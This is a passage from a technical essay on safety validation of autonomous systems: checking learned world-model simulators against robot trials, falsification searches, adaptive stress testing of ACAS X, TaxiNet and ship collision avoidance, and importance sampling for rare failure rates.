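In familiar scenes, Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones. The researchers then used an image editor to change the scenes and rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For the best policy, they compared four kinds of change: a new background, a small distracting toy, a large distracting toy, and an unfamiliar object to handle. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. Chance could fairly easily produce such a correlation with so few points, but Veo also put the changes in nearly the right order of difficulty.

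Other papers report higher correlations, using different experimental designs. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 540 physical runs. *PlayWorld* (2026) used 20 physical and 50 simulated runs for each policy, and *ProWorld* (2026) tested three policies on four tasks.

| Study | Physical tests | How the policy ran in the world model | Correlation with real success |
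|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Over 1,600 trials, 8 policy versions, 5 tasks | It acted on generated images for 8 seconds | 0.86 (one policy, changed scenes) |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 540 runs, 6 policies | Replay of its recorded actions | 0.98 |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 runs per policy | It acted on generated images | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | 3 policies, 4 tasks | It acted on generated images | 0.95 |

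The highest figure comes from replaying recorded actions, which is the easiest design. Replay is an open-loop test, so errors in the generated images cannot affect the policy's actions. The recorded actions may also reveal the result, since a robot that has dropped an object often goes back for it. *OSCAR* (2026), which compared seven policies over 65 sessions, also used replay, so neither result provides much evidence about closed-loop testing.

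Predicted success rates can also be far from the real ones even when the correlation is high. If three policies have real success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% and a simulator predicts 50%, 65% and 80%, the correlation is a perfect 1. The simulator would correctly identify the best policy, but it would put the worst one's failure rate at 50% instead of 80%. The errors can go in either direction, which makes them harder to correct. Veo's predictions were lower than the real success rates, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy.

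Contact between the robot and objects often causes these errors. Choromanski and colleagues show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another one, and *RoboWorld* (2026) shows objects falling apart or changing shape when the robot touches them. Video models also tend to show a grasp succeeding when it should have failed. In *DreamTrue* (2026), this error inflated the scores of weak policies most. Further training to correct it reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

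### Failures the simulator gets wrong

Safety testers need to know how a system fails as well as how often. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models can show both, using seven world models and five robot policies on 20 two-armed tasks. The main reference was RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, in which each policy ran 50 times per task. Using a simulator as the reference allowed many more comparisons than hardware would, but it does not show how well the world models match real robots.

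Even the success rates agreed much less well than in the studies above. The best world model had an average correlation of 0.60 with the reference and the worst had −0.31, whereas two runs of the reference had a correlation of 0.94. One probable reason is that Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each task, so correctly predicting that some tasks are hard for every policy did not improve a world model's result. Three of the five policies were also versions of one network trained on different amounts of data, so the policies differed less from one another.

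The world models reproduced the types of failure less accurately. In one task, a policy failed while grasping a small block in 66% of runs and while placing a block in 16%. In one world model, those rates were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on that model would have spent time on placing when grasping was the larger problem.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes with a large difference in success rate and measured the difference again with new random seeds, so that lucky runs would not exaggerate it. The seven world models predicted too small a difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate in the reference simulator from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and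 two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

This is a serious problem for testing. A tester wants to find the point where a small change turns a pass into a failure, such as the 0.595-second delay in the braking example, but these models smooth out that transition.

### Shared blind spots

Developers want learned simulators mainly for rare and dangerous cases, which are also the cases with the least training data. For example, Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published network that predicts a four-legged robot's next movement from its recent ones. The released data contained 200 seconds of walking and no falls. Walking policies that fell in all 80 runs in a conventional physics simulator fell in at most 0.2% of runs in simulators that Singh trained on these data. Even when given the true movements up to the last fifth of a second before a fall,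 the learned simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

Singh worked alone with a hand-built physics model and no robot, so the exact figures may not carry over to hardware. The cause is still very plausible, because a recording of flawless walking contains no examples of falling. The policies were also trained inside these simulators, and such training steers a policy towards simulator errors that favour it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model used to train a policy cannot by itself certify that policy.

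A simulator and a driving network can share a weakness even if the network was not trained in the simulator. In the earlier example, one pedestrian in ten wears a dark coat at dusk, and the camera network always misses these pedestrians. Suppose the world model learned from recordings similar to the network's, with few dark coats in them, and draws four out of five such pedestrians with a brighter coat or a clearer outline than they would have in reality. The network detects those four, so the simulated failure rate is 2% instead of 10%. Running a million more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

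Companies have practical reasons to let the simulator and the driving policy overlap. They use their best driving data for both, and sometimes the same network. Nvidia turned an early version of OmniDreams into a driving policy, which it later tested in OmniDreams alongside three others. The policy ranked first, but it also ranked first in NuRec, so there is no sign that OmniDreams gave it an overall advantage. However, a ranking based on all incidents would be unlikely to reveal a rare mistake that the policy and simulator had both inherited.

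Waymo would presumably reply that Genie 3 was trained on far more than Waymo's driving logs. This is a good argument about appearance, because a model trained on thousands of videos of people at dusk is less likely to draw every coat too bright. It is less convincing for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no laser scans, and it is weaker if the driving network starts from a similar general-purpose model.

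Developers can also add failures to the training data. *ProWorld* uses simulated failures to stop its model from predicting successes that would not happen. *PlayWorld* trains on data from a robot that plays with objects by itself, which produces more varied contacts than careful demonstrations. Such data should help models predict dropped objects. Collecting enough real crashes seems harder, and simulated crashes bring back the errors of the conventional simulator.

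### How to check a learned simulator

Image quality is the easiest thing to score, but it is a poor guide to safety. *DrivingGen* (2026) reports that generic video scores overlook details that matter for safety, and *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a convincing simulator can still rank policies wrongly. Nvidia's researchers also ran separate vehicle and lane detectors on their generated images to check that cars and lane lines appeared where the drawing had put them. This check catches missing cars but may not flag a pedestrian who is too easy to see, because easier detection improves the detector's score.

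Some learned simulators estimate their own uncertainty, often by comparing several networks' predictions of the same outcome. The simulator is probably less reliable when the predictions differ. Singh found that this disagreement was good at ranking errors by size but greatly underestimated how large they were. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. A tester could use the disagreement to decide which runs to repeat elsewhere, but not to put an error bar on a failure rate.

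Running a policy whose real behaviour is already known is a better check than measuring prediction error. Singh made 18 altered copies of the published simulator by adjusting it in small steps. All of them predicted the next few movements more accurately than the original, yet policies trained in 13 of them could not walk properly. Ranking the simulators by how well a trusted walking policy performed in each worked much better than ranking them by prediction error. But the result may partly reflect how much each copy differed from the original, and a team building its first robot has no trusted policy to use.

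The choice of policies for such a check also matters. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* proposes testing the simulator by searching for policies that score well through visual glitches or impossible contacts. If a language model decides whether a video shows a success, its judgments need checking too, since the one in *RoboWorld* was more lenient than people.

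Physical tests can confirm the failures that a learned simulator finds, so a false alarm wastes only an afternoon in the laboratory. Choromanski and colleagues tested their best policy in simulated scenes edited to include a hazard. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. They rebuilt such scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour on the real robot.

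Testers also have to repeat a random sample of the passes, because repeating only the failures would never reveal failures that the simulator missed. As with flaky tests, 29 repeats are enough for a 95% chance of finding a wrong pass if one in ten is wrong. If one in a thousand is wrong, it takes about 3,000 repeats.

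## Searching for failures

A tester who has a simulator and a scoring rule still has to choose which situations to simulate. If one run in a million ends in a crash, a tester who picks situations at random needs a million runs on average to see one. Falsification programs are designed to find a crash in fewer runs by using the results of earlier runs to choose the next one.

### Moving towards a failure

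Most of these programs try to push the robustness value, the margin by which a run satisfied the specification, below zero. Song and colleagues give the classic procedure, which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

```
history = []
repeat until the budget runs out:
    x = propose(history)          # choose a disturbance
    run = simulate(x)
    score = robustness(run)
    if score < 0: return x        # a failure
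    history.append((x, score))    # informs the next proposal
return "no failure found"
```

In the braking example, the disturbance is the detection delay τ, and the robustness value is 8.93 − 15τ metres. A program that tries 0.4 s and then 0.5 s gets 2.93 m and 1.43 m. Longer delays lower the value, so it tries 0.6 s next, gets −0.07 m and stops.

This works because the score falls steadily as the delay grows. Suppose the tester instead varies the brightness of the pedestrian's coat, and the network detects the pedestrian after 0.4 s if the coat is above a certain brightness and never otherwise. Every passing run then scores 2.93 m, however bright the coat is, so the program has no slope to follow. Learned components probably cause many abrupt changes in the score like this one. If the network's confidence drops as the coat darkens, adding that confidence to the score would restore a slope.

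A search can also get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest point. Simulated annealing, one of the oldest remedies, sometimes accepts a worse result to climb out. It moves to a disturbance whose score is higher by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), where β sets how strictly the search rejects worse results. With β = 1 per metre, it has a 37% chance of accepting a run that is 1 m safer.

### How the main methods choose the next test

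Evolutionary search keeps a population of disturbance trajectories. It combines parts of the lowest-scoring ones, changes some values at random, and repeats the process with the offspring.

Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to the scores so far. The surrogate predicts a score for any untested disturbance and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then simulates a disturbance whose predicted score is low or very uncertain.

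Tree search builds a trajectory one disturbance at a time and returns to promising beginnings to try different continuations. A variant called Las Vegas tree search tries long, extreme disturbances first, such as the strongest possible gust held for ten seconds, and uses finer ones only if those don't cause a failure.

Reinforcement learning trains an adversary that chooses each disturbance based on the current situation. Once trained, the adversary can produce failures from many starting points without a new search. The table draws mainly on the survey by Corso and colleagues.

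| Method | What it needs | Where it does well | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | A score for each complete run | Very large input spaces | Long runs, flat scores |
| Bayesian optimisation | A score, which may be noisy | Slow simulators with few inputs | Many inputs or many thousands of runs |
| Tree search | Exact replay, or a way to restore an earlier state | Failures that build up over several steps | Very long runs, flaky simulators |
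| Reinforcement learning | Control at every step, usually with a view of the state | Long runs, random surroundings | Small budgets, unstable training |

These limits are easy to reach. Wind in three directions over 50 time steps already takes 150 numbers to describe, which is a lot for an ordinary surrogate. Tree search relies on the same disturbances leading to the same situation each time, and in a flaky simulator such as CARLA they often would not.

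### Adaptive stress testing

A search that accepts any failure will often return a useless one. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most likely failure, which is the second of the three tasks in Corso and colleagues' notation.

They treat the search as a series of decisions. At each time step t, an adversary chooses a disturbance xₜ, which has probability p(xₜ | sₜ) in the current state sₜ. The adversary tries to maximise the product

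p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

on the condition that the run ends in a failure. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead of multiplying them, so Lee and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The adversary receives

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end,
- a bonus R if the run ends in a failure,
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

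The bonus has to be large enough that a collision scores higher than a safe run. In the braking example, suppose again that the network misses the pedestrian in 10% of images, independently. Missing the pedestrian in the first six images causes a collision and scores 6 × ln 0.1 = −13.8. Detecting the pedestrian in the first image scores ln 0.9 = −0.1, minus 8.9 because the car stops 8.9 m short, for a total of −9.0. With no bonus, the adversary would prefer the safe run. With a bonus of 100, the collision scores 86.2, and the adversary can improve its total only by finding a more likely collision.

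The software Lee and colleagues wanted to test was a compiled program with hidden memory, so they could neither read nor restore its state. Instead, they let the adversary choose a random seed at each step, which the simulator used to draw a disturbance from p(x | s). They could then return to a situation by replaying the same seeds.

A tree search then looks for the best sequence of seeds. At each point it picks the seed with the highest value of

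Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward that followed this seed, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has tried this seed, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours seeds that it has rarely tried. Since the supply of seeds is practically endless, it adds a new one only when the number already tried is below 0.5 × N^0.85, which is about 25 after 100 visits. On reaching a new point, it finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path.

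### Near-collisions with ACAS X

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace TCAS, the system airliners already carried. The designers of ACAS X computed its advice by optimisation rather than by training a network, but it is as opaque as a trained network to a tester who has only the compiled program.

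Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They drew the aircraft's starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data, favouring those likely to lead to dangerous encounters. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The adversary controlled how they flew when they were not following an instruction. The sensors had no noise.

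With 2,000 simulations per encounter, the search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations each, it found one in 25 of 100. The search was more effective than plain random sampling, which found no near-collisions when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time on the same laptop. The search results do not measure how often ACAS X fails in flight, because both the starting positions and the adversary made failure more likely.

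Several failures involved the pilot's delay. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. Other near-collisions involved fast turns, steep descents or a pilot who at first moved against the instruction, and most had more than one cause.

The most useful result came from the encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates its instructions in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, followed the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The designers already knew about this design flaw and were working on it, but the search found it without any information about where to look, which is good evidence for the method.

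Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that one system handles and the other does not. They ran two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the adversary when only one copy failed. In 2,700 encounters, they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed. When they reversed the roles, they found 22 in which only TCAS failed. These results agree with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17 to 54% fewer near-collisions. Lee and colleagues emphasise a different count, 28 near-collisions against 39, but they kept the ten best runs from every encounter, and some of those are probably variants of one failure.

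Some of the ACAS X failures came from a deliberate trade-off. ACAS X issues about half as many alerts as TCAS, partly because it waits longer before alerting, which can leave too little time when an aircraft is turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. A developer could use the same comparison to look for situations that a new software release handles worse than the old one.

A search can only find failures caused by something it is allowed to vary. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors, so they could not have found a near-collision caused by sensor noise. The JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), based on a recent textbook, covers such failures. In its example, two aircraft are on a collision course, and a series of observation errors misleads the controller, which can be a neural network.

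### An adversary for ships

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision avoidance. The adversary steered two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each, with a limit of 30° on the chosen angle. The system under test was a simple hand-written rule that slowed the ship and turned it to starboard to avoid the most threatening other ship. The rule could respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness the researchers knew about in advance.

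Sitorus and colleagues compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms, training each five times on 100 traffic situations. An algorithm with a memory of earlier observations caused a collision in 66.8% of those situations on average, the same algorithm without memory in 65.2%, and a third algorithm in 51.8%. They present the memory as an advantage, but the version without it ranged from 58% to 71% across training runs, so the 1.6-point difference is weak evidence. The results with memory varied less between runs.

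When the researchers changed the rule to turn to port instead of starboard, the trained adversary's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. The new rule was probably no safer, since it had the same weakness. After more training on both versions, the adversary caused collisions in 55% of situations with either one. A developer who tests a new release with an old adversary could easily conclude that the release is safer when the adversary is just outdated.

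### TaxiNet

Searches can also lead engineers to the cause of a failure, as they did with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A hand-written controller turns the estimates into steering commands.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested Boeing's taxiing system with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates tests from a Scenic program, and X-Plane, a flight simulator that drew the camera images and calculated the aircraft's motion. Boeing did not tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

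Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because many tests started farther away, up to 8 m to either side, Fremont and colleagues used a weaker version:

F[0,10] G (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5 m).

The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the runway centerline in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The tests varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

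To find out why, the team plotted the robustness value against each of these quantities. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along it, near a crossing where a second runway obscured the markings. It was harder to explain why the results were erratic on clear afternoons but very good at noon, when the images were brightest.

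The team noticed in the images that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They reran the clear days with shadows switched off in X-Plane, and the erratic results disappeared. They then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle and repeated the failed tests. The aircraft passed every time, so the network, not the controller, caused all the failures.

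Next, they retrained the network on new X-Plane images, using the same number as Boeing had.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly over the ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but even the best version usually strayed several metres at the crossing. That version also did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding failures to the training data could also make a network worse. The team took the network trained on random conditions and trained it further with 20% more images. Its success rate fell from 82% to 73% when the extra images all came from the crossing, but rose to 85% when they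 were random.

Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy. The gains may also be partly specific to X-Plane, which supplied both the new training images and the tests.

### When random sampling does as well

The TaxiNet team found failures by random sampling, and a more sophisticated search would hardly have helped. When 45% of runs fail, random sampling finds a failure in about two runs on average. Even for the best retrained version, which left the runway in 0.5% of runs, it would take about 200 runs on average, or less than two hours of simulated time. More sophisticated searches are worthwhile when failures are much rarer, as they were with ACAS X.

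Any claim about a search method needs a comparison with random search. Sitorus and colleagues compared their three algorithms only with one another. Training each adversary took 10 million decisions, or roughly 15,000 simulated voyages for each traffic situation. Random waypoints might also have caused many collisions over that many voyages, especially against a rule with a known weakness.

Evidence on learned controllers is less encouraging than the ACAS X result. Song and colleagues ran existing falsification methods on both the trained and the hand-designed controllers of their nine industrial systems. They concluded that the methods, mostly designed for traditional controllers, were not effective enough on trained ones. Flat scores and sudden drops, as in the dark coat example, may partly explain this. The comparison dates from 2022, so it provides little evidence about newer tools.

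ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, gives a more regular comparison. Its falsification category uses shared models, including a neural network that controls a levitating magnet. Entrants repeat each search because the methods involve chance, and they report how often they found a failure and how many simulations they needed. This is a fair measure of speed, but a tool gets no credit for finding a second kind of failure.

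### Many copies of one failure

A search that has found one failure tends to keep testing near it. When Fremont and colleagues used an adaptive sampler to look for failures in a retrained TaxiNet, after about 1,200 runs it was placing 95% of its tests between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway. Those tests were useful for confirming the problem at the crossing but would have revealed little about other problems.

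One remedy is to reward tests that differ from earlier ones. Corso and colleagues describe several measures of coverage, such as the size of the largest region that contains no test. Good coverage becomes hard to achieve as inputs are added. TaxiNet's tests varied only six quantities, yet trying ten values of each in every combination would take a million runs, or almost a year of simulated taxiing. The distance between tests also doesn't reliably show whether their failures have the same cause. Of two runs on the same afternoon, one could fail because of the shadow and the other because of the crossing.

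Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, try to sample all failures in proportion to their probability. Let v(s) be the chance that a run now in state s will end in a failure. Their method picks each disturbance x with probability

p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s),

where s′ is the state that x leads to. Suppose another driver brakes hard in 1% of encounters, which leads to a crash 20% of the time, and otherwise drives normally, which leads to a crash 0.1% of the time. The method would then start 67% of its crashes with hard braking and 33% with normal driving. A search for the single most likely crash would return only one of the two kinds.

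Calculating v is hard because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of cars. In the driving simulation used by Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, each car can be in 900 states, so two cars have 810,000 combinations and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. They therefore solved the problem for pairs of cars and trained a small network to combine the answers. This method found more failures than random sampling did, with both two and five cars. But the car under test followed hand-written rules, and a learned driver that reacts to camera images would have far more states.

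### Crashes that nobody could avoid

The log-probability term in adaptive stress testing makes the search less likely to return absurd situations, but only to the extent that p(x) is realistic. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which a pilot suddenly steered towards a passing aircraft. They judged these even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early warning of nearby traffic that real pilots get. Testers can also impose rules directly, for example by penalising simulated drivers who break traffic laws.

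A likely crash can still be unavoidable, so testers need to check separately whether the system could have prevented it. In the braking example, the car needs 16.07 m to stop even with no detection delay. If a search varies the distance and finds a collision with a pedestrian who appears 15 m ahead, no camera network could have prevented it at that speed. At 20 m, a network that detected the pedestrian in less than 0.26 s could have prevented the collision. The 15 m case may still deserve attention, because a careful driver might have slowed down before passing the parked van that hid the pedestrian.

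Fremont and colleagues built this check into their tests by limiting the starting positions and angles so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time. Reruns with perfect estimates confirmed that every failure was avoidable. The comparison between ACAS X and TCAS provides a similar check, since a near-collision that one system avoids was not inevitable. In the ship tests, the limit on angles and a penalty for abrupt changes of course keep the adversary's movements plausible. But real ships rarely try to hit one another, and even a much better system might not have avoided some of those collisions.

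### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near-collision. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the search had missed one or none was possible. Both happened in the ship study. In one traffic situation, only two of the three algorithms caused a collision. In another, only the algorithm with the worst average did, by making a much sharper turn. In two others, none of the three caused a collision, apparently because the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach the ship under test.

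A search that finds no failures is therefore more convincing if it uses several different methods, and if it can find a known fault planted in the system. Neither measures the remaining risk. A long series of passes on disturbances drawn at random from p(x) would put an upper limit on the failure probability, but passes on disturbances chosen by a search program do not, because the program does not choose them as often as they occur.

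## Estimating how often a system fails

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is to draw disturbances at random from p(x), simulate each one and count the failures. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, works for any system that can run in a simulator, but it is very slow when failures are rare.

### Counting failures

Suppose the true failure probability is P and the tester makes n independent runs. The estimate is the share of runs that fail, and its standard error, as a fraction of P, is

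√((1 − P) / (nP)).

As in road testing, the error depends on the number of failures observed, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare failures are. The number of disturbances does not appear in the formula for the error, so a test with 150 wind values needs no more runs than a test with one.

In the braking example, the car hits the pedestrian if the detection delay τ exceeds 0.595 s. Suppose the delays follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 s and a standard deviation of 0.07 s. The threshold is then 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the failure probability is about 1.2 in 100,000. Seeing 100 failures takes about 8 million runs. If each run lasts ten seconds and the simulator works in real time, these runs take two and a half years on one machine, and testing the next software release would take as many runs again.

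### Sampling dangerous cases more often

In importance sampling, the tester draws disturbances from a different distribution, q(x), that makes failures common, and then corrects the result. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q(x):

P = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over samples from q, so the tester can estimate it as

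P ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Each failure counts as w failures. If a disturbance is a thousand times as likely under q as under p, a failure with that disturbance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every failure that can occur under p can also occur under q.

In the braking example, the tester could keep the spread at 0.07 s and move the centre of the samples from 0.3 s to the threshold, 0.595 s. Half of the runs now fail. A failure right at the threshold has a weight of about 0.00014, and a failure at 0.65 s has a weight of about 0.000005. If a is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations (4.22 here) and Q(a) is the chance that a normal variable exceeds a, the number of runs for a relative error e is

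n = (exp(a²) × Q(2a) / Q(a)² − 1) / e².

The bracket comes to about 4.8, so an error of 10% takes about 480 runs instead of 8 million.

The best possible q contains only failures, in proportion to their probability under p. Every weight would then equal P, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing P, so testers approximate it. A bad approximation can increase the number of runs needed. If the tester centres the samples on 0.8 s, for example, nearly every run fails, but most failures have tiny weights and the same accuracy takes about 31,000 runs.

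Leaving failures out of the sampling distribution q is worse. A tester who samples only delays above 0.65 s gets an estimate 43 times too low, because most of the failure probability lies at shorter delays, just above the failure threshold. The tester can't detect this from the runs, since they all fail and the calculated error looks small. The same problem occurs when a system can fail in two ways and q covers only one.

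### Guarding against a bad guess

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, protect against missed failures by drawing some samples from the original distribution:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x).

Here s(x) concentrates on the cases that a statistical model predicts will fail, and α is the share of samples it receives. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), because q is never smaller than (1 − α) times p. With α at one half, the braking example takes about 1,050 runs instead of 480, which is a small increase given the protection.

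Because the weights are capped, Dietrich and colleagues could also prove an upper limit on the failure probability. With confidence 1 − β,

P ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α)),

where Z is the estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. They tried it on a car that must brake behind another car, where about 0.8% of starting conditions led to a crash. The limit approached the true value faster than the standard limit from plain Monte Carlo. On a simulated drone the gain was slight. After a million runs, the two limits were 1.38% and 1.43%, against a true value of about 1.37%. The statistical model had missed some of the drone's failures, so aiming at the predicted ones helped little.

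The limit is much less useful for failure rates well below 1%, because its last term does not shrink with P. In the braking example, with α at one half, guaranteeing at 95% confidence that P is below twice its true value would take about 1.4 million runs. Plain Monte Carlo with the standard limit would typically need about half a million. A thousand well-chosen runs can therefore give a good estimate of a rare failure's probability, but they are far too few for this kind of guarantee.

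### Long runs

A real test has a disturbance at every time step, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights at all its steps. This product can vary enormously from run to run. Suppose a tester shifts 50 disturbances by half a standard deviation each, and none of them affects whether the car crashes. The shifts alone multiply the number of runs needed by more than 250,000.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, reduce the problem by training a small neural network that maps the current state to a distribution over the next disturbance only. In one test, a controller balanced a pendulum against random pushes. All 200 plain Monte Carlo runs were safe. The trained network had learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, and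 its 200 runs included failures on both sides.

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events, so it needs no weights. Suppose again that the camera network misses the pedestrian in 10% of images, independently, and that the car crashes if the first six images are all misses. The tester starts 1,000 runs and keeps the 100 or so in which the first image is a miss. The program copies their saved states until it again has 1,000 runs, continues each copy with fresh randomness, and keeps those in which the second image is also a miss. After six stages, the estimate is the product of the six fractions kept, about one in a million. These 6,000 short simulations give an error of about 23% if the copies behave independently. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 19 million runs to get the same error.

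*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies this method to communication networks. The simulator must be able to save its complete state and restart from it, which rules out some commercial software. The tester also has to choose the stages, and *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) reports that efficiency depends strongly on this choice. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), adaptive versions choose the stages during the test, typically by keeping a fixed share of the runs, those that have come closest to failing. The method, adaptive or not, doesn't help much with failures that have no intermediate steps, such as a neural network never detecting a dark coat.

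### Traffic trained to be dangerous

The best-known use of importance sampling on driving software is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to act dangerously at chosen moments and corrected the crash count with weights.

They started from a traffic model based on large recordings of real driving. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each vehicle a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres, which are a left or right lane change and 31 levels of braking or acceleration. These probabilities make up p(x).

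In the accelerated test, a formula picks out the nearby vehicle that could most easily cause a crash and the manoeuvre that would do it. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre, between 0.1% and 99.9%. All other vehicles follow the traffic model, so they don't affect the weight. Suppose a driver would cut in at a given moment with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises this to 1 in 10. A crash after the cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the driver does something else, the weight rises slightly, to 1.11. Because the network changes the probabilities at only a few moments, the product of the weights stays manageable even on long drives.

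The network's reward comes directly from the variance of the estimate. A run without a crash gets a reward of zero, while a run with a crash gets a penalty equal to the product of two weights, one calculated with the network's current probabilities and the other with the probabilities that produced the run. The penalty is large if the crash is fairly likely in normal traffic but the network rarely produces it. The network can reduce the penalty by producing such crashes more often, which makes the estimate more precise.

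Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because almost nothing in normal traffic is informative. At most time steps, no manoeuvre by a nearby car could cause a crash within the next second. Feng and colleagues' method, dense reinforcement learning, deletes these time steps from the training data and joins up the rest. The tests still run in full.

They first compared the dense method with the ordinary one on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest cars and tried to cause as many crashes as possible. The dense method dropped 80.5% of complete runs and 99.3% of time steps. It learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary method, which used all the data, made no progress.

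When the network learned from runs it had generated itself, it could also lower its penalty by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate. The resulting tests underestimated the crash rate, which is a dangerous error in a safety test. Feng and colleagues prevented this by generating the training runs with a fixed rule that used the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

### What the speed-up amounted to

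The main experiment tested a simulated car over 400 m of two-lane highway. In normal traffic it crashed in about one run in 6 million. In the trained traffic it crashed in about one run in 310, and each crash counted on average as one twenty-thousandth of a crash. To get a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, Feng and colleagues needed 190 million runs in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic. The weighted results also matched normal traffic on crash types and impact speeds, within the precision of the experiment.

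| Test | Runs in normal traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

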